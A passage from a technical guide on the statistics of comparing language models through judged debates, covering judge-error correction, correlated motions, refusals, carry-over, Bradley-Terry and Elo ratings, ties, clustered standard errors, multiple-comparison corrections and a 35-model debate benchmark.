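A's whole lead came from the judge's bonus. An organiser who knew only that the judge agreed with people 78% of the time would have used 0.78 for both q_A and q_B. The correction would then have given 62.5%, increasing A's false lead. The labels therefore have to come from debates between the two models being compared, and the organiser has to count the two kinds of error separately.

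The correction adds uncertainty. If we treat the debates as independent for simplicity, its 95% interval runs from 36% to 63%, wider than the 43% to 57% from the 200 human verdicts alone. The condition in Lee and colleagues implies that, for a close contest and a judge with equal error rates, the judge must agree with people about 85% of the time before the correction beats using the same human labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena data, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The students in the study by Moniri and colleagues agreed with GPT-4 on 76% to 86% of debates, so debate judges may also be near or below the threshold.

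For many comparisons, human labels are more useful for choosing a judge and checking whether it gives one debater a bonus than for correcting the final score. The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the labelled and unlabelled debates. Drawing the labelled motions at random from the full set helps ensure this. A new debater needs new labels, because the judge may rate its style higher or lower.

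### Related motions

Some problems affect the certainty of a result without favouring either model. The most common is a list of motions that repeats a few topics. With m motions per topic and a correlation of r between leads on the same topic, N motions provide only as much information as N divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, would if they were independent. The table assumes 200 motions, ten on each of 20 topics. The last column shows how often a test that treats the motions as unrelated would find a difference between two models that are equal across topics in general.

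| Correlation within a topic | Design effect | Equivalent unrelated motions | False positives at the nominal 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 138 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 71 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 40% |

When motions within a topic are related, A's average lead varies more from topic to topic than chance would explain. With ten pairs per topic and unrelated motions, the variance of the topic averages should be about one tenth of the variance of single pair scores. If the ratio is 0.28 instead, the design effect is 2.8.

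If it is too late to spread the motions over more topics, the organiser can treat each topic as one observation. The permutation test then exchanges the models' names on all ten motions in a topic together, and the bootstrap resamples whole topics. A significant result at the 5% level requires at least six topics, for the same reason that the sign test requires six sweeps.

### Pairs lost to refusals and failures

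A model may refuse to argue one side of a motion, run out of space or return an empty speech. Judges can also fail to do their task. In Han and Kim's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of its 10,000 judging requests, Sonnet refused 39, and the other three judges refused none.

If the organiser discards only the failed debate, one model gets an extra debate on the easier side. Discarding the whole pair restores the balance, but the remaining motions may no longer be typical. If A refuses uncomfortable motions, and those are the ones it argues badly, discarding them makes its score too high.

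Suppose A fails on 20 of 200 motions and averages 54% on the other 180. If A would have lost every debate on the 20 missing motions, its average over all 200 would be 48.6%. If it would have won them all, its average would be 58.6%. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show that the missing debates could change the winner.

A report should list failures by model, side and cause, because an uneven count is a sign of this error. A fixed number of retries, chosen beforehand and equal for both models, will recover many technical failures. The organiser should also decide in advance whether a refusal counts as a loss. Counting it as one is reasonable if users need a model that will argue any side, but not if the aim is to measure how well a model argues when it agrees to argue.

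A program should never fill in a default winner when a verdict is missing. If it awards a randomly chosen share u of the verdicts to PRO, A's expected lead in swapped pairs shrinks to (1 − u) times its proper size. With a judge like Mistral 7B, u is close to 1, so the lead almost disappears.

### Models that argue better for what they believe

Carro and colleagues' debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own views. Swapping sides partly corrects for this because each model argues for its own view in one debate and against it in the other, whether or not the two models agree about the motion. The advantage cancels out if it is equally large for both models.

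If one model gains more than the other from defending its own views, averaging over swapped sides may not suit the intended use. Suppose A is 60 Elo points stronger than B when both defend their own views, and 60 points weaker when both argue against them. The models would score equally over swapped pairs on motions where they disagree, but someone who lets each model argue for what it believes would find A clearly better.

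To detect this, the organiser can ask each model for its view before the debates, in several wordings, and compare A's win rate in the two kinds of debate. On a motion where A favours PRO and B favours CON, only one assignment lets both defend their own views, so swapping sides can't cancel the side advantage within each win rate. The organiser has to estimate that advantage separately, for example from debates between two copies of one model.

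### Carry-over, and judging both debates together

Medical researchers use a similar design, the crossover trial. Each patient takes two treatments one after the other, and half the patients take them in the opposite order. The weakness is carry-over, where the first treatment still has an effect during the second period.

Suppose drug A lowers blood pressure by 10 points and drug B by 6, but 4 points of A's effect carry over into the next period. Patients who take A first show a reduction of 10 on both drugs. Patients who take B first show a reduction of 6 on B and 10 on A. The measured difference between the drugs therefore averages 2 points instead of the true 4. Reversing the order cancels carry-over only if both drugs leave the same amount behind, so researchers usually leave a washout period between treatments, long enough for the first to wear off.

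Separate calls to a language model need no washout, because the model's weights don't change during a debate and a new conversation contains nothing from the last one. Carry-over returns if the organiser runs both debates in one conversation, leaves a memory feature on or gives an agent access to its old notes. The symptom is that A's results depend on which debate of the pair came first. People who judge both debates on a motion also remember the first, so the two debates should have different judges, or each judge should see them in random order.

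The provider may update a model partway through the comparison. If A argues PRO in all the first week's debates and CON in all the second week's, the effect of the update can't be separated from the effect of the side. Running the two debates of each pair close together, in random order, avoids this.

When a judge assesses both debates in a single call, its first verdict can carry over to the second. It may favor the model that won the first debate, or give each model one win to appear fair. Suppose A is 50 points stronger on balanced motions, and the judge always gives both debates to the winner of the first. Every pair is then a sweep, and A wins 57% of them. The sweep formula assumes two independent verdicts, so it would estimate a gap of only 25 points. If the judge always awards one win each, there are no sweeps and the comparison can't show which model is stronger.

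An organiser can check whether judging both debates of a pair in one call affects the verdicts by having the same judge reassess a sample of the pairs in separate calls. If the share of splits changes noticeably, the joint verdicts are unreliable. Separate calls are the simplest remedy and also make it harder for the judge to notice that Red in one debate writes like Blue in the other.

### Motions that don't match the intended use

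The average pair score depends on the mix of motions. Suppose A scores 60% on policy motions and 45% on science motions. On a list of 80 policy motions and 20 science motions, A averages 57%. If four fifths of the debates the model is intended for are about science, A's expected score is 48%, and B is the better choice.

Swapping sides cannot reveal a mismatch between the motions and the intended use, because both models debate the same list. Pair scores will differ between types of motion, but the organiser can see this only by labelling the types and reporting their scores separately. Ideally, the organiser describes the intended use first and then draws motions at random from those that fit it.

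Reweighting the results corrects the average but makes it less precise. In this example, the 20 science motions would carry 80% of the weight. If pair scores vary equally on both subjects, the weighted average from 100 motions is only as precise as an unweighted average from 31. Adding science motions is then a better use of the budget than repeating the policy debates.

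## From pairwise results to a ranking

Ten models form 45 pairings, and the results rarely fit a single order perfectly. A Bradley-Terry fit combines them into one rating per model. It also makes each comparison more precise if one scale can describe all the models.

### Fitting three models

Suppose A, B and C all debate one another in swapped pairs, and each pairing produces 50 sweeps.

| Pairing | Sweeps | Gap from this match alone (Elo) | Fitted gap (Elo) | Sweeps predicted by the fit |
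|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 30–20 | 35 | 50 | 32–18 |
| B–C | 30–20 | 35 | 50 | 32–18 |
| A–C | 40–10 | 120 | 100 | 38–12 |

The gaps from the separate matches are inconsistent. If A is 35 points ahead of B and B is 35 ahead of C, A should be 70 ahead of C, but their direct match gives a gap of 120. The fit finds the three strengths that make all the observed sweeps most probable. It can omit the splits because side advantage cancels in the ratio of sweeps.

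*RankJudge* (2026) sets out the standard procedure. Every strength π starts at 1, and the program then repeatedly replaces each one with

new π_i = W_i / [sum over opponents k of n_ik/(π_i + π_k)],

where W_i is the number of sweeps that model i won and n_ik is the number of sweeps between i and k. A won 70 sweeps, so its first new value is 70/(50/2 + 50/2) = 1.4. B gets 1.0 and C gets 0.6. The second round gives 1.53, 0.96 and 0.53. Eventually A's strength settles at 1.78 times B's, and B's at 1.78 times C's. Since 200 × log10(1.78) is 50, the ratings are +50, 0 and −50 if the organiser sets their average to zero. The fit reproduces each model's total number of wins, but not the score of each match.

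Most statistics programs can do the same with logistic regression. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French site where people compare chatbots, uses one column per model, with +1 for the first model in a comparison, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest. The rating is then 1000 + 400 × β/ln(10), where β is the model's coefficient. For sweeps, the multiplier is 200 instead of 400.

A model that never wins has no finite rating. In the results of Moniri and colleagues, Vicuna-7b lost all 115 of its sweeps, so its best-fitting strength is zero and its Elo rating is minus infinity. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) recommends handling such cases with a prior, an assumption that the strengths come from a bell curve. The prior keeps every rating finite by pulling extreme ones towards the average, so a report should state how strong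 it is.

### What shared opponents add

The match between A and B alone gives A a lead of 35 points, with a 95% interval from −14 to 84. Their matches against C give a second estimate. A is 120 points ahead of C and B is 35 ahead of C, so A is 85 points ahead of B. This estimate is less precise (7 to 163) because it combines the errors of two matches. The fit effectively averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, and puts A 50 points ahead, with an interval from 8 to 92.

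The debates with C therefore narrow the interval from ±49 to ±42 points, with no extra debates between A and B. The gain grows with the number of models. If K similar models all meet equally often, the variance of each gap is 2/K of the variance from the direct match alone. With ten models that is one fifth, as if A and B had debated each other five times as often.

The added precision depends on the assumption that strengths lie on one scale. The direct score of 30–20 isn't significant (p = 0.20), and the fitted lead is significant only because of the results against C. If A is unusually good against C, the fit wrongly gives it an advantage over B.

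### Side advantage, speaking order and ties

An organiser can also fit every debate instead of only the sweeps:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + g × S + h × O.

The θs are the models' strengths in log-odds. As before, S is +1 when A argues PRO and O is +1 when A opens; each is −1 otherwise. The side advantage g differs between motions, while h, the effect of opening, can be the same for all debates or differ between judges. Glickman fitted a term like h to 24,888 games from the US Open chess championships. Between two players of average strength, White's odds of winning a game that wasn't drawn were 1.2 to 1, equivalent to about 32 Elo points.

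Leaving these terms out makes gaps look too small, even in a balanced design. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated this effect for judges that favour one position on the page. The judge's apparent response to quality is multiplied by about 1 − D², where D is the difference between how often it chooses the first and the second of two equally good replies. If it chooses the first 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and its apparent response shrinks to about 36% of its true size. Averaging over both orders removes the preference for one position but not the shrinkage. The same formula applies to side advantage. If the easier side wins 80% of the time, D is 0.6, and a 50-point gap looks like 32 points.

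The shrinkage doesn't change the ranking if every pairing has the same mix of motions and judges, but otherwise it can. On MT-Bench, an older set of chatbot comparisons, a fit without position effects ranked claude-v1 first. A fit with position effects ranked GPT-4 first, as human votes did.

A program can also make the opposite error if it estimates a separate g for every motion and each motion has only one swapped pair. When A sweeps a motion, the best estimate of g for that motion is zero, and the program treats the sweep as two independent wins for A. The estimated gap is then exactly twice the correct one, so a score of 30–20 in sweeps gives 70 points instead of 35. Fitting only the sweeps avoids this, as does a mixed model, which assumes that the side advantages come from one bell curve and estimates its width.

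Ties need a further term. In Davidson's model, which Glickman extends, the three outcomes have these relative probabilities:

A wins : tie : B wins = π_A : ν × √(π_A × π_B) : π_B.

A larger ν means more ties, but doesn't affect the ratio of A's wins to B's. The formula also describes a swapped pair. If d is A's lead in log-odds per debate, then

A sweeps : split : B sweeps = e^(2d) : (e^g + e^(−g)) × e^d : 1.

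This is Davidson's model with ν = e^g + e^(−g) and a strength gap of 2d. A program that receives whole pairs as wins, ties and losses therefore reports twice the gap per debate. Counting splits as half a win in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit has the opposite effect. For a model that is 100 Elo points stronger, on motions with a side advantage of 200 points, the three methods give:

| What the program fits | Gap it reports |
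|---|---|
| Whole pairs, with splits as ties in Davidson's model | 200 |
| Whole pairs, with splits as half a win | 74 |
| Sweeps, with the factor of 200 | 100 |

Davidson's model uses the same tie parameter, ν, for all competitors, but Glickman found that strong chess players draw more often. With no advantage for White, the fitted formula gives a draw rate of 24% for two average players and 28% for two strong ones. (The paper prints 49% for the strong players, but this doesn't follow from its formula.) If strong debaters also tie more often, counting ties as half a win will bring the scores at the top of the ranking closer together.

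### What counts as one observation

An ordinary logistic regression treats every verdict as independent, which gives the wrong standard errors for swapped pairs. For two equal models, the fit predicts a score of ½ in each debate. A's scores differ from this prediction by +½ and −½ after a split, and by +½ and +½ after a sweep by A. The ordinary standard error squares these differences separately, which gives a total of ½ per pair in both cases. The correct one adds the two differences before squaring, which gives 0 for a split and 1 for a sweep. When 30% of pairs are sweeps, the average per pair is 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the correct standard error is 23% smaller.

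Extra judges, like repeated readings by one judge, cause the opposite error by making the ordinary standard error too small. If three judges always agree, it is too small by a factor of 1.7.

Cluster-robust standard errors handle both problems by adding up the errors within each group before squaring the total. The right group depends on what the observations share. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents by votes, groups the votes by judge because each task appears only once but one judge casts many votes. A debate organiser usually has few judges and many motions. If A argues well about taxes, it gains against every opponent on a tax motion, so all the debates on that motion belong in one group. Grouping by swapped pair is enough only if each motion is used for just one swapped pair.

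*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives one real example in which accounting for groups of related questions made standard errors up to three times as large. A bootstrap accounts for this grouping by drawing whole groups at random and refitting all the ratings each time. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) resamples creative tasks in this way, and a debate organiser would resample motions.

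### Why each gap needs its own interval

Rankings often print an interval beside each rating, and readers check whether two of them overlap. In the three-model example, the answer depends on where the organiser puts the zero of the scale:

| Zero point | Interval for A | Interval for B | Overlap? | Interval for A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the three models | 25 to 75 | −24 to 24 | no | 8 to 92 |
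| Model C | 56 to 144 | 8 to 92 | yes | 8 to 92 |

The debates and the fit are the same in both rows. When C is the zero point, any luck C had moves A and B up or down together. That makes their separate intervals wide, but cancels out when we subtract one rating from the other. The correct variance takes this into account:

variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

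The fitting program can supply the covariance. With a bootstrap, the organiser subtracts B's rating from A's after each refit and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

*CoArena* leaves out the covariances when it calculates its bands of possible ranks, and argues that this makes the bands wider and therefore safer. But if the ratings have a fixed average, the covariances are negative on average, so leaving them out makes the standard error of a typical gap between two ratings too small. In the three-model example, the standard error of A's lead over B would be 18% too small. With 35 models in a balanced schedule, the error is only about 1%.

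### Elo ratings and the order of matches

Sequential Elo ratings depend on match order because each update reduces the weight of earlier results. For two equal models and a step size K of 32, each new match reduces that weight by about 9%, so a result loses half its weight after seven more matches. Even after 1,000 matches, the final rating gap mostly reflects the last few dozen matches and is typically off by about 75 points. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same 1,000 matches has a standard error of 11 points.

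Averaging over reshuffled orders solves this problem because every match is then early in some orders and late in others. With the 100 reshuffles that Boubdir and colleagues recommended in 2023, the average ratings in their tables had standard errors of less than one point at K = 1 and about three points at K = 16. These errors include only the noise left by the shuffling. More reshuffles would shrink them towards zero, but the 1,000 matches would still leave an uncertainty of about ±22 points in the rating gap between two similar models.

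Reshuffling doesn't correct a poor choice of K either. In one of Boubdir and colleagues' simulations, A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time. With K = 1, the average ratings over 100 reshuffles put B ahead of A, 1,454 to 1,434, because B had gained points from beating C and the steps were too small for A's rating to catch up. With K = 16, A was correctly ahead, 1,460 to 1,453.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) challenged the advice to reshuffle. Using 2,858 human comparisons between 11 models, they calculated Elo ratings twice, each time averaging over 10,000 reshuffles, and two models swapped places between the two calculations. They concluded that Elo is unsuitable for ranking language models. A simpler explanation is that the two models were practically tied. Averages over that many reshuffles hardly change from one calculation to the next, so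 two models could swap places only if the gap between them was tiny. An interval for the gap would have shown that the data couldn't separate them.

Daynauth and colleagues also looked at triples in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third. On Chatbot Arena data, the Bradley-Terry ranking kept the three in that order in 77% of cases and the Elo ranking in 68%. Elo predicted new results better on the same data, where the number of matches per model was very uneven. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small, balanced schedules, partly because it has no K-factor to choose.

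### Correcting for 45 comparisons

If ten models are equally strong, testing all 45 pairings at the 5% level produces 2.25 false differences on average. In a balanced schedule, the chance of at least one false difference is about 63%.

Holm's correction limits the chance of at least one false positive among the 45 pairings to 5% or less. The organiser sorts the 45 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45 = 0.0011, the next with 0.05/44, the third with 0.05/43 and so on. At the first p-value above its limit, the organiser treats that pairing and all the remaining ones as unresolved. The Bonferroni correction is simpler and slightly stricter, because it uses 0.0011 for every pairing. According to Kotawala, it multiplies the sample needed for a given difference by 2.14.

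In the 36 pairings of Moniri and colleagues, the exact sign test found a significant difference in 28 without correction and in 18 under Holm's method. Holm's first and strictest limit is 0.05/36 = 0.0014, and the 18 smallest p-values pass because they are all below 0.001. The next p-value, 0.0039 from a score of 9–0, exceeds its limit of 0.05/18 = 0.0028, so the procedure stops there.

These results also give an interval for each model's rank. Among M models,

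best possible rank = 1 + the number of models that are significantly better,

worst possible rank = M − the number of models that are significantly worse.

| Model | Ranks without correction | Ranks with Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70b | 2–3 | 2–6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2–6 | 2–7 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3–5 | 2–7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3–6 | 2–7 |
| Llama-2-13b | 5–6 | 2–8 |
| Llama-2-7b | 6–8 | 3–9 |
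| Vicuna-13b | 7–9 | 6–9 |
| Vicuna-7b | 8–9 | 7–9 |

All the intervals in the last column are correct at once with at least 95% probability, for this judge and this kind of motion. GPT-4 is clearly first and the two Vicuna models are near the bottom, but there is little evidence about the order in between. These intervals use only direct matches. A Bradley-Terry fit would narrow some of them by adding indirect evidence.

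Finding one model's rank among ten requires correcting for nine comparisons, instead of the 45 needed to rank all ten. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes these two cases. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the covariances of the ratings to calculate how large the largest error is likely to be. For ten models in a balanced schedule, this lowers the required gap from 3.26 standard errors with Bonferroni to 3.16.

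The choice of the unit of observation usually matters more than the choice of correction. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on exam questions from 57 subjects. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had only one possible rank. When they treated each subject as one observation so that they could draw conclusions about new subjects, the intervals overlapped and any of three models could be fourth. A debate ranking could change just as much depending on whether each verdict or each topic counts as one observation.

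All these intervals assume that the organiser checks the results only once. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times as results arrived. Ordinary rank intervals at the 5% level were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs. An organiser who publishes a running ranking therefore needs tests that allow repeated checks.

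### A debate benchmark with 35 models

In June 2026, Lech Mazur's public debate benchmark ranked 35 models using 1,569 complete swapped pairs on 678 motions, with panels of three judges. The 35 models form 595 pairings, so any two models had met in only 2.6 swapped pairs on average. Each model had taken part in about 90 swapped pairs.

These counts are enough for a rough estimate of the error. If the models are similar in strength, the opponents are evenly mixed and the motions are balanced, the gap between two models has a standard error of 36 Elo points per debate, or a 95% interval of ±71 points. If the easier side wins 80% of the time, the interval widens to ±89 points. Averaging three judges narrows the interval somewhat. Each motion was used for an average of 2.3 swapped pairs, and this repetition may widen it.

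Neighbouring ranks are usually much closer together than that. Suppose the 35 models were spread evenly over 700 points, giving the top model odds of 56 to 1 against the bottom one. Neighbours would be about 21 points apart. On balanced motions, the debates could not separate a model in the middle from the three above it or the three below it. After a Bonferroni correction for all 595 pairings, the interval for a gap would be ±142 points, and the model could have any of 13 ranks. Even without this correction, separating two neighbours 20 points apart with 80% power would take about 40,000 swapped pairs.

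The benchmark is therefore large enough to distinguish the top, middle and bottom of the field. It can separate neighbouring models only when the gap between them is unusually wide, at least 70 to 90 points.

The judges agreed on 58% of winners when ties counted and on 85% when they did not, so most disagreements were between a tie and a win. Agreements without ties made up at most 58% of all comparisons, so comparisons without ties made up at most 68% (0.58/0.85). The judges picked opposite winners in 15% of those, or at most about 10% of all comparisons. Much of the uncertainty about a single debate is about whether it was close enough to be a tie, so the treatment of ties can noticeably change the size of the gaps.

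Readers of such a ranking also need to know whether its points refer to single debates or to whole pairs. A lead of 100 points per debate means winning 64% of debates. If the ratings come from whole pairs, with splits treated as ties in Davidson's model, a 100-point lead corresponds to 50 points per debate, or winning 57% of debates. Gaps and their intervals are both twice as large on the pair scale, so the choice of scale doesn't affect which ranks are separated.

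### Cycles, and when to trust the direct match

Sometimes model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking is consistent with all three results. If each winner leads by 40 sweeps to 20, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same rating and predicts even matches, although each direct result is significant on its own (p = 0.01).

Luck alone produces many cycles. Three equally strong models can produce eight combinations of winners, two of which are cycles, so about a quarter of such triples will form one. Ten models contain 120 triples, which means about 30 cycles if all ten are equally strong. An organiser should therefore test whether chance could explain a cycle before looking for another cause. If the models' strengths fit on a single scale, the direct gaps around a loop add up to zero, apart from chance. In the cycle above, each gap is about 60 points and the sum is 181,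 with a standard error of 41, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the earlier three-model example, the sum is 35 + 35 − 120 = −50, with a standard error of 47, which is compatible with a single scale.

How often cycles occur also depends on how one counts them. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) first counts the instructions on which a judge prefers A's reply to B's and B's to C's, but not A's to C's. This count treats a judge that gives A a 49% chance of beating C the same as one that gives A no chance, so the paper also measures how far the preferences are from fitting a single scale.

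A real cycle can come from styles that work well against particular opponents, or from the schedule. If A and B debated mostly economics while B and C debated mostly science, the two matches measured different abilities. Using the same motions and judges for all pairings prevents this.

When choosing between two models, their direct match should override the ranking if it clearly conflicts with the indirect evidence. That evidence should come only from their results against other opponents, because the fitted gap already includes the direct match. In the three-model example, the direct estimate of A's lead over B is 35 points and the indirect estimate is 85. These differ by only about one standard error, so the combined estimate of 50 is the better guide. In the 40–20 cycle, the direct match puts C 60 points ahead of A, while the results against B put A 120 points ahead of C. C is therefore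 the better choice for similar debates, even though they are tied in the ranking.

The direct match also needs enough debates to be reliable. Mazur's benchmark averages 2.6 swapped pairs per pairing, so a typical pairing can't reach the six sweeps needed for a significant result. Among 595 pairings, about 30 would conflict with the indirect evidence at the 5% level by chance. A surprising result found by searching through all the pairings is a reason to rerun that match on new motions before relying on the result.
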